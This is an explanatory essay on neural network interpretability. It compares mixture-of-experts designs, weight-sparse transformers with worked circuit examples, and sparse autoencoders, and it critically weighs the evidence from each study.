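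Companies build mixture-of-experts models for efficiency, since the models can run as little as 2–15% of their parameters on each input (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, *RouterInterp*, 2026). In April 2026, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey observed in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* that the ten top-ranked models with published designs on one leaderboard were all mixtures of experts. If width and sparsity make neurons readable, companies are already building much of what interpretability needs. *A research bet on SAE-like expert architectures*, a 2026 call for collaborators, describes the hoped-for design as a large pool of small units, where a person could read each unit's contribution to the residual stream.

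Yang and colleagues tested the premise on small chess models before building their own design. Widening the MLP layers raised the coverage score more than widening the residual stream did. Making activations sparser usually raised the score too, especially in larger models, but the sparsest setting wasn't always best.

### Experts as one wide layer

The gating network, or router, scores every expert. The few it picks get weights $\omega_j$ that add up to 1, and the rest get zero.

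Suppose there are $M$ experts with $D$ neurons each. Let $a^{(j)}$ be the activations inside expert $j$ and $V_{out}^{(j)}$ the matrix of its neurons' value vectors. The layer's output is then

$$y = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \omega_j \left(V_{out}^{(j)} a^{(j)}\right) = \sum_{j=1}^{M} V_{out}^{(j)} \left(\omega_j a^{(j)}\right) = \left[V_{out}^{(1)} \;\cdots\; V_{out}^{(M)}\right] \begin{bmatrix} \omega_1 a^{(1)} \\ \vdots \\ \omega_M a^{(M)} \end{bmatrix}$$

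The first step moves a scalar past a matrix, which doesn't change the product. The second places the matrices side by side and stacks the scaled activations into one long vector. The result is exactly an MLP layer with $MD$ neurons.

For example, take 8 experts with 2 neurons each, of which the router picks 2.

| Expert | Router score | Weight $\omega_j$ | Activations | Entries in the long list |
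|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.73 | 4.0, 0 | 2.92, 0 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.27 | 1.0, 2.0 | 0.27, 0.54 |
| The other six | 0.5 or less | 0 | skipped | twelve zeros |

Three of the list's 16 entries are non-zero, so the output is a weighted sum of three value vectors. The model computed only four neurons to get this output.

A neuron in an ordinary layer fires whenever the input matches its key, but a neuron in this wide layer fires only if the router also picks its expert. A neuron for "knight on f3" may therefore stay at zero even when there is a knight on f3. A description based on the key alone would predict too many firings.

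### MoE-X

The equivalence guarantees zeros only in the experts that the router skips. Most experts use smooth activation functions such as GELU, which resembles ReLU but gives small non-zero values for most negative inputs, so nearly every neuron in a chosen expert is active to some degree. The router is trained only to improve predictions, so its training doesn't favor experts with few active neurons. Yang and colleagues changed both the activation function and the router in a model called MoE-X.

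The first change was to use ReLU inside the experts. The chess version has 8 experts of 2,048 neurons and runs 2 at a time, so 4,096 of its 16,384 neurons can fire on a token. With GELU, an average of about 4,091 were non-zero. With ReLU, the number was about 166, or 1% of the full width. (The contrast is a little flattering, since many of the 4,091 may have been very close to zero.)

The other change was a router that picks the experts likely to have the fewest active neurons. Counting active neurons directly would require running every expert, which routing is meant to avoid, so the router estimates the count from statistics of each expert's weights.

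1. A neuron's input is $h = \sum_i w_i x_i$, where $w_i$ is its weight on dimension $i$ of the token's vector. For each dimension, treat the $D$ weights in the expert as independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $s_i$.
2. A sum of independent normal variables is also normal, so $h$ has mean $\mu_h = \sum_i \mu_i x_i$ and variance $s_h^2 = \sum_i s_i^2 x_i^2$.
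3. ReLU leaves a neuron on when $h$ is positive, which has probability $\Phi(\mu_h / s_h)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.
4. The expert should therefore have about $D\,\Phi(\mu_h / s_h)$ active neurons.
5. The router gives it the score $-\mathrm{erf}\big(\mu_h / (\sqrt{2}\, s_h)\big)$, which equals $1 - 2\Phi(\mu_h/s_h)$ and is therefore highest for the sparsest expert. It then keeps the top scores and converts them to weights as usual.

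Take the input (2, 1) and two experts whose weights have standard deviations of 0.5 and 1. If expert A's mean weights are (−0.5, 0.2), then $\mu_h = -0.8$ and $s_h = 1.41$, so about 29% of its neurons should be on, or 585 of 2,048. If expert B's means are (0.1, 0.1), $\mu_h$ is 0.3 and the estimate is 58%, or about 1,196. The router prefers A. (The implementation formulas in the paper omit a square root and divide by the variance, but the derivation needs the standard deviation.)

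The estimate seems good enough for ranking experts, even though a trained expert's weights aren't random draws. Across 5,000 sentences, the router's scores had a correlation stronger than −0.95 with the number of active neurons. The scores depend on the experts' own weights, so when training raises an expert's score, it also pushes that expert towards sparser activations. The sparsest expert may not be the right one for a token, though, since an expert with nothing relevant to the token could also have few active neurons.

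Yang and colleagues tested the two changes separately. They used two metrics, coverage and a reconstruction score, both from Karvonen and colleagues' chess work. The reconstruction score measures how well the whole board can be recovered from the neurons' high-precision signals.

| Experts | Router | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | standard | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| GELU | sparsity-aware | 0.404 | 0.740 |
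| ReLU | standard | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| ReLU | sparsity-aware | 0.428 | 0.840 |

ReLU accounts for nearly all of the gain in reconstruction, adding 0.095 by itself. The router adds another 0.011 when combined with ReLU, and only 0.006 without it. Each result is a single figure with no error margin, so the router's contribution could be noise. Coverage hardly changes in any version.

ReLU isn't enough by itself, though. When Yang and colleagues made the same swap in a dense model with the same number of active parameters, both scores fell slightly. The table therefore supports combining many experts with sparse activations within them, but gives little support for the more elaborate router.

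### Monet

With only eight experts, each one is still very large and has to cover many concepts. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) used 262,144 experts per layer in *Monet*, hoping that each expert could represent one concept.

The obstacle is memory. An earlier design called PEER stores each tiny expert separately, and by Park and colleagues' count a million of them would take 4.3 billion parameters per layer in a model with a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions. Monet builds its experts from shared parts instead. In the "horizontal" version, a layer stores 512 first halves $U_i$ and 512 second halves $V_j$, and any first half can combine with any second half:

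$$E_{ij}(x) = V_j\, \sigma(U_i x + b_i) + c_j$$

Here $\sigma$ is the activation function, and $b_i$ and $c_j$ are constants that belong to the parts. There are 512 × 512 = 262,144 pairs but only 1,024 parts to store, so memory grows with the square root of the number of experts. A "vertical" version takes half of each expert's hidden neurons from one set of parts and half from the other.

The router scores the two sets separately, and an expert's weight is the product of its parts' weights, $g_i g'_j$. Two extra training terms push the router to use all the parts and to favour one part strongly for each token.

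Sharing parts makes Monet affordable, but it also ties the experts together. Leaving out the constants, and considering a single set of router scores, the horizontal layer simplifies to

$$\sum_{i,j} g_i g'_j V_j\, \sigma(U_i x) = \Big(\sum_j g'_j V_j\Big)\Big(\sum_i g_i\, \sigma(U_i x)\Big)$$

If a token needs experts (3, 7) and (5, 2), the layer must also run (3, 2) and (5, 7). Yang and colleagues suspect that this interdependence is why Monet did worse than MoE-X on their chess tests. An expert also has no weights of its own, because each first half belongs to 512 experts.

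Park and colleagues report many experts that seem to represent a single concept. One responds to names of US states, including abbreviations such as "Va." and the state in "Santa Fe, New Mexico-based". Another, in a model trained on code, responds to text strings in several programming languages. They also had a chat version of Monet describe its own experts. For each expert, they averaged the vectors of the tokens that activated it, used the result as the vector for a made-up word, and asked the model what the word meant. For an expert on cartilage, the model's descriptions included "a thin, flexible, and protective membrane", which is close but not quite right.

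Some of the labels don't fit their examples well. Park and colleagues contrast two experts that respond to "Bay", one for places such as the Bay Area and one for Bayesian statistics. The Bayesian expert fits its label well, but seven of the ten strongest examples for the places expert are the word "Water" in names such as "San Diego County Water Authority", so "regional bodies in the United States" might be a better description. These are also selected examples of strong activations, so they can't show what share of the 262,144 experts are readable.

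### Superposition in small mixtures of experts

MoE-X and Monet are research models. Ordinary mixtures of experts may also be readable without those models' design changes, and small models with known features give one reason to expect this.

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) repeated Elhage and colleagues' compression experiments with a router and several experts, keeping the total number of parameters the same. In one comparison, the dense model compressed 20 features into six dimensions, while the mixture split the six dimensions evenly among three experts. Features in different experts couldn't interfere with each other, because only one expert ran at a time. In larger versions, superposition fell as the number of experts rose, until the models stored about one feature per dimension.

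Some of that improvement came from storing fewer features, since the mixture kept 8 of the 20 while the dense model kept 10. The mixtures also reconstructed their inputs less accurately than the dense models, though the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. This is the same tradeoff as in the triangle example, where dropping concept C removes the interference but loses C.

Chaudhari and colleagues also use "monosemantic" to mean "with less superposition". Two features can be at right angles, and so not interfere, even though each is spread over the same two neurons. Their result therefore supports the idea that experts reduce interference, but doesn't show that individual neurons become readable.

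### Neurons inside large models' experts

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tested neurons in 12 large models. They trained simple classifiers to detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of code, from only $k$ neurons at a time. If a classifier does as well with one neuron as with 64, the concept probably has its own neuron.

Single neurons in experts often did nearly as well as larger groups, while single neurons in dense models usually did much worse. The gap was widest in models that run a small share of their experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs about 6% of its experts, did better than Mixtral, which runs 25%. Total size doesn't seem to explain the difference, since OLMoE, with 7 billion parameters and 1 billion active, beat a dense model of the same total size from the same family.

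However, the method favours mixtures of experts in two ways. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent to it, so the router had already done some of the sorting. They also reported the best result from any expert in any layer, and a model with 64 experts per layer has many more chances of a high score than a dense one. The evidence suggests that neurons in mixtures of experts are more specialised, but how much more is uncertain.

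### What whole experts specialise in

Herbst and colleagues then argued that whole experts are interpretable and that each performs a narrow task. They had a language model label experts using the 20 passages where each expert added most to the residual stream. One expert closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and another continues chemical suffixes such as "-ine". A second language model used each label to pick out the matching passages from 10 positive and 10 negative examples, and most labels got an F1 above 0.8.

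Another test used new prompts written to fit the labels of 30 experts. In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the expected word. On prompts written for other experts, it didn't run in 80% of cases. That control is weaker than it sounds, because the model runs only 8 of 64 experts per token, so it skips any given expert about 87% of the time on average.

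Lasy and colleagues disagree that each expert has only one task. They used SAE features as stand-ins for narrow topics and, for each expert, found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it. They sorted descriptions of the features into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert's 20 features fell into about 11 clusters on average, fewer than the 16.6 expected by chance. One expert ran on both C preprocessor directives and text about herbs and spices.

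Eleven clusters don't rule out broader themes, since a field such as medicine could easily cover several of the 50. But herbs and preprocessor directives have no obvious theme in common, and Lasy and colleagues offer two reasons why training might produce such mixtures:

- Topics that rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference, just as rarely coinciding concepts can share neurons.
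- Training usually includes a penalty for using experts unevenly. If a batch of text covers only a few topics, the router has to spread each topic over many experts to avoid the penalty.

Lasy and colleagues also question the high scores of Herbst and colleagues' labels. When half the examples are positive, always answering "yes" gets an F1 of 0.67. Lasy and colleagues made only 15% of the examples positive, which lowers that baseline to 0.26, and used a stricter judge. Herbst and colleagues' method then scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and 0.31 on OLMoE. Descriptions that combined many SAE features scored 0.49 and 0.60. Experts can therefore be partly described, but the better descriptions are lists of unrelated topics, and they depend on the SAEs that built-in sparsity was supposed to replace.

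This is consistent with the finding that neurons inside experts are more specialised. An expert with one neuron for herbs and another for preprocessor directives would respond to unrelated topics, but each neuron would still be interpretable.

Other studies also find that whole experts specialise little by subject. Park and colleagues found no expert in OLMoE that the router chose at least twice as often for one academic field as for any other. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found groups of two to five experts per layer that received up to 70% of the routing weight on exam questions in every field. Disabling one such group in a late layer cut the share of correct answers from 39% to 3%, but they didn't disable other experts for comparison. By default, they also recorded the routing at the last token of each question, which in a multiple-choice test may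 be much the same whatever the subject. That would make the routing look more uniform than it is.

*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) explains why routing needn't follow human categories. The router only multiplies a token's vector by a matrix, so tokens with similar vectors get similar experts. Any specialisation reflects how the model arranges its vectors, so understanding the experts is at least as hard as understanding that arrangement. The paper also proves, for a simplified model, that penalising uneven use of experts makes the router ignore whatever the tokens in a batch have in common. With small batches, this may include their topic.

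### Units other than the expert

Ye and colleagues accept that single experts are mixed and look instead at the sequence of experts a token passes through. In gpt-oss-20b, they recorded the top expert in each of nine middle layers for about 10 million tokens. Tokens with identical paths often had related meanings, even across languages. One path contained "overseas" and two Chinese words for it. In another model, the colon took different paths in a time of day, a Python type annotation and the introduction to a list.

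With 32 experts per layer, however, there are about 35 trillion possible nine-layer paths. Two tokens that share a path must have had fairly similar vectors in all nine layers, so it is not very surprising that their meanings are related. Paths may be good labels for what a token means in context, but they don't identify a small part of the network that processes that meaning.

In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) scored each neuron inside the experts by the size of its contribution to the layer's output, including the router's weight. They used nine kinds of text, covering chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code, and compared the top 6.25% of neurons for different samples. Across six models, two samples of the same kind shared 58–74% of their top neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15–24%. Neurons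 chosen at random would overlap by about 6%.

The router's choice of experts accounted for only part of the overlap within a kind of text, which was 22 to 40 percentage points higher than it would have been if each expert had supplied the same number of neurons at random. On average, 13–23% of experts held 66–83% of the neurons that made the top set for only one kind of text. The router tended to favour those experts for that text, but they also served other subjects.

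That explains how earlier studies found both subject preferences and mixed experts in the same sort of model. It also suggests that neurons are a better unit to study than whole experts, although a neuron that matters for medical text may still respond to several unrelated medical concepts. Only 28–40% of the top neurons for each kind of text were exclusive to it, partly because Zhou and colleagues counted multiple-choice questions and free text on the same subject as different kinds.

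## The case for removing most of the connections

Knowing what makes a neuron fire doesn't explain how the network arrives at that response. In the Sparse Transformer, only eight neurons per layer fire on a token, but each reads all 256 entries of the residual stream and writes to all 256. To find out why one neuron fires when a character is hungry, someone would have to trace 256 input weights back to everything that earlier layers added to those entries. Neurons in a mixture-of-experts model have the same problem.

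Gao and colleagues at OpenAI limit the number of connections instead. The company's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the central bet as training networks with many more neurons than usual but only a few dozen connections per neuron.

The main argument is that a network with few connections would use them more efficiently by giving each concept its own channel, meaning a single entry of the residual stream. Suppose a model spreads the concept "inside a list" over 100 channels. A neuron that needs the concept must then use 100 weights to read it, and a neuron that supplies it must use 100 weights to write it. If the concept has its own channel, each neuron needs only one weight for it. When training can keep only 1 weight in 1,000, this leaves far more weights for everything else the model has to learn. Using several neurons where one would do also wastes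 weights.

Zero weights also make connections easier to trace. When concepts overlap, as in the triangle example, a neuron that reads concept A also picks up a little of B and C. In a dense network, the weights that cause these accidental effects, called interference weights, look just like useful ones. A short note by one of the researchers, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, argues that the main advantage of zero weights is certainty that no such interference exists. This certainty applies to neurons and channels, and it extends to concepts only if each concept has its own neuron or channel.

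Finally, weight sparsity, like activation sparsity, removes the need for a second model. Gao and colleagues argue that circuits built from learned features leave out computations that nobody fully understands, so the circuits may partly reflect the tool that produced them. In a weight-sparse model, the circuit consists of the model's own weights.

### An earlier version with only the last layer sparse

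In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) removed connections from the last layer of trained classifiers, which turns the network's features into a score for each class. In a standard image classifier, this layer uses all 2,048 features for every class. Wong and colleagues refitted it with a penalty that set most of its weights to zero, and found that about 20 features per class were enough for good accuracy. In their main comparison, accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, fell from 74% to 72%.

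They then tested whether a short list of features fairly summarized each layer. With only the ten strongest features per class, the sparse layer's accuracy was 70%, while the dense layer's fell to 58%. Removing those ten features instead reduced the sparse layer's accuracy to 11%, but the dense layer still reached 55%. A list of a dense layer's top features can therefore leave out much of what the layer uses.

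People also found the sparse layer easier to predict. Annotators saw pictures of five features that the model used for an unnamed class, then chose which of three photographs the model would score highest for that class. They were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the dense one, compared with 33% for guessing. Five features are a much larger part of a list of 20 than of a list of 2,048, but the practical benefit of a short list is that people can see more of it at once.

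This method shows how the last layer combines features, but not how the network computes them, because the earlier layers stay dense. Gao and colleagues make every weight matrix sparse, and they impose the sparsity during training instead of afterwards.

### Training with mostly zero weights

The models are transformers similar to GPT-2, and most have eight layers and 2,048 residual channels. They are trained on about 35 billion tokens of Python code written by other language models. About 10 billion of these tokens are especially simple and repetitive, in the hope that interesting circuits would appear in small models.

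At each step, AdamW, a standard training algorithm, updates all the weights, including those that are zero. The rule described earlier then keeps only the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix. The share it keeps falls steadily over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models, then stays at the target.

A removed connection can come back only if a single update makes its weight larger than one of the surviving weights. Gao and colleagues suspect that their method doesn't search efficiently for the best connections to keep. It also leaves many neurons dead, so to reduce the number, they make the rule keep at least four weights for every neuron and attention channel. Sparser models needed larger update steps, so the step size grows as the number of non-zero weights falls. Without this adjustment, the gradual schedule had no benefit.

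Two other features make the models easier to read. Activations are sparse too, with only the largest quarter at each point staying non-zero. The models also have a dense table that predicts the next token from the current token alone, so the sparse weights don't have to memorise common pairs. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, more than the 0.9 million non-zero weights in the smallest networks. Each entry has an obvious meaning, so the table doesn't make the model much harder to read, but including it means that more than 1 in 1,000 of the model's weights are non-zero.

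### Finding the circuit for a task

Each of Gao and colleagues' 20 Python tasks gives the model a choice between two possible next tokens.

| Task | The model chooses between |
|---|---|
| Close a string with the mark that opened it | `')` and `")` |
| Close a flat or nested list | `]` and `]]` |
| Continue a line about a variable that holds a set or a string | `.add` and `+=` |
| Open a file for reading or writing, judging by its name | `'r'` and `'w'` |
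| Continue a "for" loop or a "while" loop | `in` and `:` |

The search for a task's smallest circuit treats the network as a set of nodes. A node is a neuron, one channel inside an attention layer, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. Each node $i$ gets a mask $m_i$, which is 1 if the node belongs to the circuit and 0 if it doesn't. The node's activation $x_i$ then becomes

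$$m_i x_i + (1 - m_i)\,\bar{x}_i$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is its average over the training data. A node outside the circuit can therefore supply a constant, but it can't pass on anything about the current text.

Trying every combination of masks would be impossible, so the researchers learn them. Each mask depends on a number $\tau_i$ and is 1 when $\tau_i$ is positive. Training adjusts these numbers, while the model's weights stay fixed, to minimise

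$$\text{task loss} + k \sum_i m_i$$

The second term adds a penalty of $k$ for every node in the circuit. Standard training can't adjust $\tau_i$ directly, because the mask is either 0 or 1 and a small change in $\tau_i$ usually doesn't change it. The algorithm therefore treats the mask as if it changed smoothly when calculating updates. This method produced far smaller circuits than ranking nodes by their estimated effect on the task.

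After training the masks, the researchers look for the fewest nodes that achieve a task loss of 0.15, equivalent to a probability of about 86% for the right token. They also rescale and shift the circuit's output scores to correct its confidence, and say it's unclear whether this is justified in general.

The final score is the geometric mean of the number of connections across tasks. If one task needs 10 connections and another needs 1,000, the ordinary average is 505, which barely reflects the easier task. The geometric mean is 100, and halving the number of connections in either circuit improves it equally.

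One set of masks must work for every token of every prompt in a task. This requirement is stricter than in the Sparse Transformer experiments, which found a separate circuit for each sentence.

### How small the circuits are

At any given task loss, circuits in the weight-sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

Part of this difference comes from the way Gao and colleagues count. Their search removes nodes, not individual connections, so every nonzero weight between the remaining nodes is counted. With ten neurons and 20 input channels, a dense circuit has 200 connections, even if most have little effect, while a sparse circuit might have 20. Removing weak connections from the dense circuits might narrow the gap. But the counting method doesn't explain the whole difference. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*,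 a replication that counted nodes, also found smaller circuits in sparse models on two of its three tasks, although it questions whether the circuits match what the full models do.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether the model depends on the circuits by switching off only the nodes in a circuit, and performance on the task collapsed. The Sparse Transformer, by contrast, kept 90% of its confidence in "mirror" after losing the circuit for that word. The tests differ too much to compare directly, but one would expect a model with fewer connections to have fewer backup routes.

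With the total number of weights fixed, keeping fewer of them non-zero makes circuits smaller and easier to read, but makes predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improves both readability and prediction. A wider model has more places to put those weights, and each neuron or channel has fewer of them. Training on more text improved prediction but generally made circuits larger.

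Making activations sparser also improved the tradeoff between prediction and circuit size, but keeping too few activations made it worse.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by one of the researchers, compares these circuits with one that other researchers found in 2022. The older circuit predicts which of two people's names comes next in a sentence. It contains over two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and leaves the MLP layers unexplained. The new method explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen attention channels and neurons. The essay acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect because the older work explained an existing model, while the new work trains a model to be easy to explain.

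A small circuit could still be impossible to understand, so Gao and colleagues studied three by hand, spending about a day on each. They chose tasks whose circuits looked simple, removed unnecessary nodes that the search had left in, and checked their descriptions by changing individual activations.

### Closing a string

The simplest circuit closes a string with the right quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and it works in four steps.

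1. The opening token is either `("` or `('`. Residual channels 205 and 207 carry this information, one for each kind of mark.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer, numbers 2790 and 863, each read one of these channels. One neuron detects double quotation marks and the other detects single ones.
3. Both neurons write to the same two channels. Channel 985 registers that there is a quotation mark of either kind, and channel 460 registers which kind it is.
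4. An attention head in layer 10 finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string, where it writes the type to channel 83.

In simplified numbers, where a neuron's activation is 1 when it detects its mark, the two neurons have the following effects.

| Token | Double-mark neuron | Single-mark neuron | Channel 985 (any mark) | Channel 460 (which mark) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `("` | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
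| `('` | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Any other | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Channel 985 adds the two neurons together, and channel 460 subtracts one from the other.

An attention head uses a query, a key and a value, which are unrelated to a neuron's key and value. The head multiplies the current token's query by the key of each token up to that point. Softmax turns the products into shares, and the head outputs the average of the tokens' values, weighted by these shares. Here the key comes from channel 985, the value comes from channel 460, and the query is roughly constant.

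Suppose the query is 4, and the key is 2 at the opening quotation mark and 0 at each of 20 other tokens. The products are 8 and 0, so the opening mark gets over 99% of the attention. The head's output is close to the mark's value, which is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Channel 83 carries this sign to the model's output, and the model predicts the matching mark.

The 12 nodes are the two channels that the neurons read, the two neurons, the two channels they write to, the head's readings of those same two channels, its query, key and value, and its output to channel 83. Two connections lead into the neurons, four lead out of them, two lead into the head and one leads out of it. The query needs no connection because it doesn't depend on the text. To check that simplification, the researchers held the query constant on all kinds of code, which raised the model's loss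 by less than a fifth as much as setting the query to zero.

This circuit is small enough to verify by following each weight. Channel 83 also keeps its meaning outside the task. Across the training data, the head's output to that channel is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings, and close to zero elsewhere. Gao and colleagues say they picked this example because it is clear, and that not all nodes are so consistent.

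The two neurons and the head's channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. A researcher would also have to explain the other 32 before claiming to know everything these parts do. But with only 41 connections, a researcher might find the circuit by reading the weights, without choosing the task first.

### Counting brackets

The second circuit, which is in a different model from the first, estimates how deeply nested a list is and determines whether the model closes it with `]` or `]]`.

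The token `[` activates three residual channels. An attention head in layer 2 combines them into a value that is high at every open bracket. The head's query is close to zero, so it attends almost equally to all the tokens and averages their values. It writes the average to channel 1249, which serves as the model's measure of nesting depth.

A head in layer 4 applies a threshold to this measure. Its query comes from the depth channel, and its attention is split between the tokens and a constant called an attention sink. When the depth signal is weak, the sink gets almost all the attention and the head outputs nothing. When the signal is strong, the tokens outweigh the sink and the head writes to channel 1079, which makes the model predict `]]`.

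This method's weakness is that the model takes an average over tokens, so it measures the share of tokens that are open brackets rather than their number. That share matches nesting depth only if the texts have similar lengths and no stray brackets. The next table shows this with invented numbers, where each open bracket counts as 1 and the model predicts `]]` when the average is above 0.15.

| Text so far | Tokens | Open brackets | Average | Prediction | Correct answer |
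|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | `]` | `]` |
| Nested list | 10 | 2 | 0.20 | `]]` | `]]` |
| Flat list after a comment containing `[` | 12 | 2 | 0.17 | `]]` | `]` |
| Long nested list | 40 | 2 | 0.05 | `]` | `]]` |

Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of mistake from the circuit and then produced them in the model. In one test, they put an unmatched bracket in a comment above a flat list, and the model closed the list with two brackets. In the other, they lengthened nested lists, up to about 70 elements. The depth signal faded as the lists grew, and the full model, not just the circuit, started to predict a single bracket.

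These predictions are better evidence than the size of the circuit. The search for the circuit used only examples of the original task, so it could have found a shortcut that works only on those examples. Such a shortcut would be unlikely to predict how the full model fails on new text. The stray-bracket test is more specific than the long-list test, since one could guess that long lists are difficult without knowing anything about the circuit.

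Dense models of similar ability also failed on the long lists. This suggests that the weakness isn't specific to sparse training, and that studying a sparse model can reveal faults in ordinary ones. It doesn't establish that the dense models also average their brackets, because they could fail for other reasons. Looking for the same averaging head inside a dense model would test this more directly.

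The circuit is also more complicated than this account. The simplified diagram has 7 nodes and 4 connections, but the six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues left out another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have 1,217 more. They removed some of these by hand because the parts seemed redundant, and strengthened others to compensate. For example, a later attention layer appears to amplify the depth signal. When the researchers replaced its contribution with a scaled copy of the earlier signal, the model's loss rose by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they deleted it, so the later layer is mostly but not entirely redundant. They point out that such rescaling can hide superposition if researchers use it carelessly.

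### Tracking a variable's type

They only partly understand the third circuit. Its task is to track whether the variable `current` holds a set or a string, which determines whether `.add` or `+=` should come next.

The circuit seems to work in two steps. Where the code defines the variable, as in `current = set()`, an attention head in layer 4 copies the variable's name to the `set()` token. When the name appears later, a head in layer 6 uses it to find the `set()` token, which now carries the same name, and copies the type to the current position.

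This account uses seven attention channels, which have 100 connections to the rest of the network. It describes the route the information takes but not every weight along the way. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task.

### What stays hard to read

Some concepts remain spread over several nodes that also serve other functions, especially in harder tasks. Gao and colleagues suggest that the models may still be too narrow, since they have thousands of neurons per layer while large sparse autoencoders have millions of features. A small amount of superposition may also be useful enough that training keeps it even under tight sparsity limits.

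Many nodes also carry information in the strength of their activation, so describing when they are active isn't enough. To test how much this matters, the researchers forced every node in a circuit to take one of two values. The circuits could still do many tasks, but not others. One node in the bracket circuit needs three levels, one each for text outside a list, in a flat list and in a nested list. Some attention keys grow steadily through the text so that recent tokens get more attention. Restricting nodes to two values generally worked better in models with more non-zero weights. Removing connections may therefore reduce the number of nodes and connections a reader has to explain while leaving more to explain about each node.

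The three circuits are also much easier to read than most of the model. The circuit for closing strings has 9 connections, but across all 20 tasks the average circuit had hundreds or thousands, depending on the model. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* says that randomly chosen neurons and connections are generally much less interpretable than those in the circuits. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) could reliably describe only 10–15% of the non-zero weights in two sparse models, though that was far more than in dense ones.

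More capable models would be harder to interpret. Gao and colleagues expect complex behaviours to have extremely large circuits, which people might need automated tools to read, and they say some behaviours may have no simple description. They haven't managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still lists this as an open problem. Because sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability, the researchers don't expect to build leading models this way. They hope instead to train a fully readable model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, or to link small sparse models to existing dense ones.

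## The case for learning features after training

If sparse models need hundreds of times as much computation as dense ones of the same ability, companies will probably keep building dense models and ordinary mixtures of experts. Dictionary learning works on those models without requiring companies to adopt a new design. Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or a transcoder doesn't change the model's own weights, so the model loses none of its ability.

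Researchers can also choose how many features to learn, whereas the number of neurons in a layer is fixed by the model's design. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer language model with 512 neurons and learned dictionaries of up to 131,072 features from it. One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training data but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires, and 98% of those on which it fires strongly. Someone who read the 20 strongest examples for each neuron would find Arabic in only one example, and would hardly notice that the model treats Arabic separately. The neuron that tracks the feature most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

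To check more typical features, one of the researchers scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The passages used for scoring came from every level of activation, which avoids the main weakness of the SoLU ratings. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't guess what it represented. The median feature scored 12, on a scale where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable.

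The dictionaries also contained distinctions the researchers hadn't thought to look for. The smallest dictionary, with 512 features, had one feature for base64, a way of writing files as strings of letters and digits. A dictionary with 4,096 features had three for base64: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary text.

Cunningham and colleagues found that the advantage of SAE features over other ways of dividing up the residual stream shrank in later layers and almost vanished in the last. They suggest that the scoring method may be partly responsible, because it is based on what makes a feature fire and not on the feature's effect on the output.

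### Why a neuron may cover two concepts even when it fires alone

Bricken and colleagues turned to dictionary learning after trying to build sparsity into models, as Anthropic had done with SoLU. They even trained models in which only one neuron could fire at a time. This rules out superposition, since a concept can't be represented by a combination of neurons that never fire together. Many neurons were still polysemantic, and the researchers concluded that the approach was "fundamentally non-viable".

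Their explanation concerns cross-entropy, the loss that language models minimise in training. For each token, it is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Suppose a text has four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by a different token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off.

| The neuron fires on | Prediction when on | Prediction when off | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
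|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A's token | one of the other three, ⅓ each | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| A and B | A's or B's token, ½ each | C's or D's token, ½ each | 0.69 | 0.50 |

In the first row, the loss is zero in context A but $\ln 3 = 1.10$ in each of the other three contexts, which make up three-quarters of the text. In the second row, the loss is $\ln 2 = 0.69$ in every context, so the polysemantic neuron has the lower average loss. With squared error, the two rows have the same loss. SAEs train on squared error, so Bricken and colleagues argue that an SAE can have clean features even when a language model can't have clean neurons.

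The example depends on a shortage of neurons. With only two contexts, a single neuron could tell them apart perfectly, and mixing would gain nothing. The same is true of larger layers, such as one that receives 100 equally common contexts and in which exactly one neuron fires at a time. With 50 neurons, the loss is 0.69 if each neuron covers two contexts, and 2.01 if 49 neurons cover one context each and the last covers the other 51. With 100 neurons, each context can have its own neuron, so the loss is zero and any sharing would raise it.

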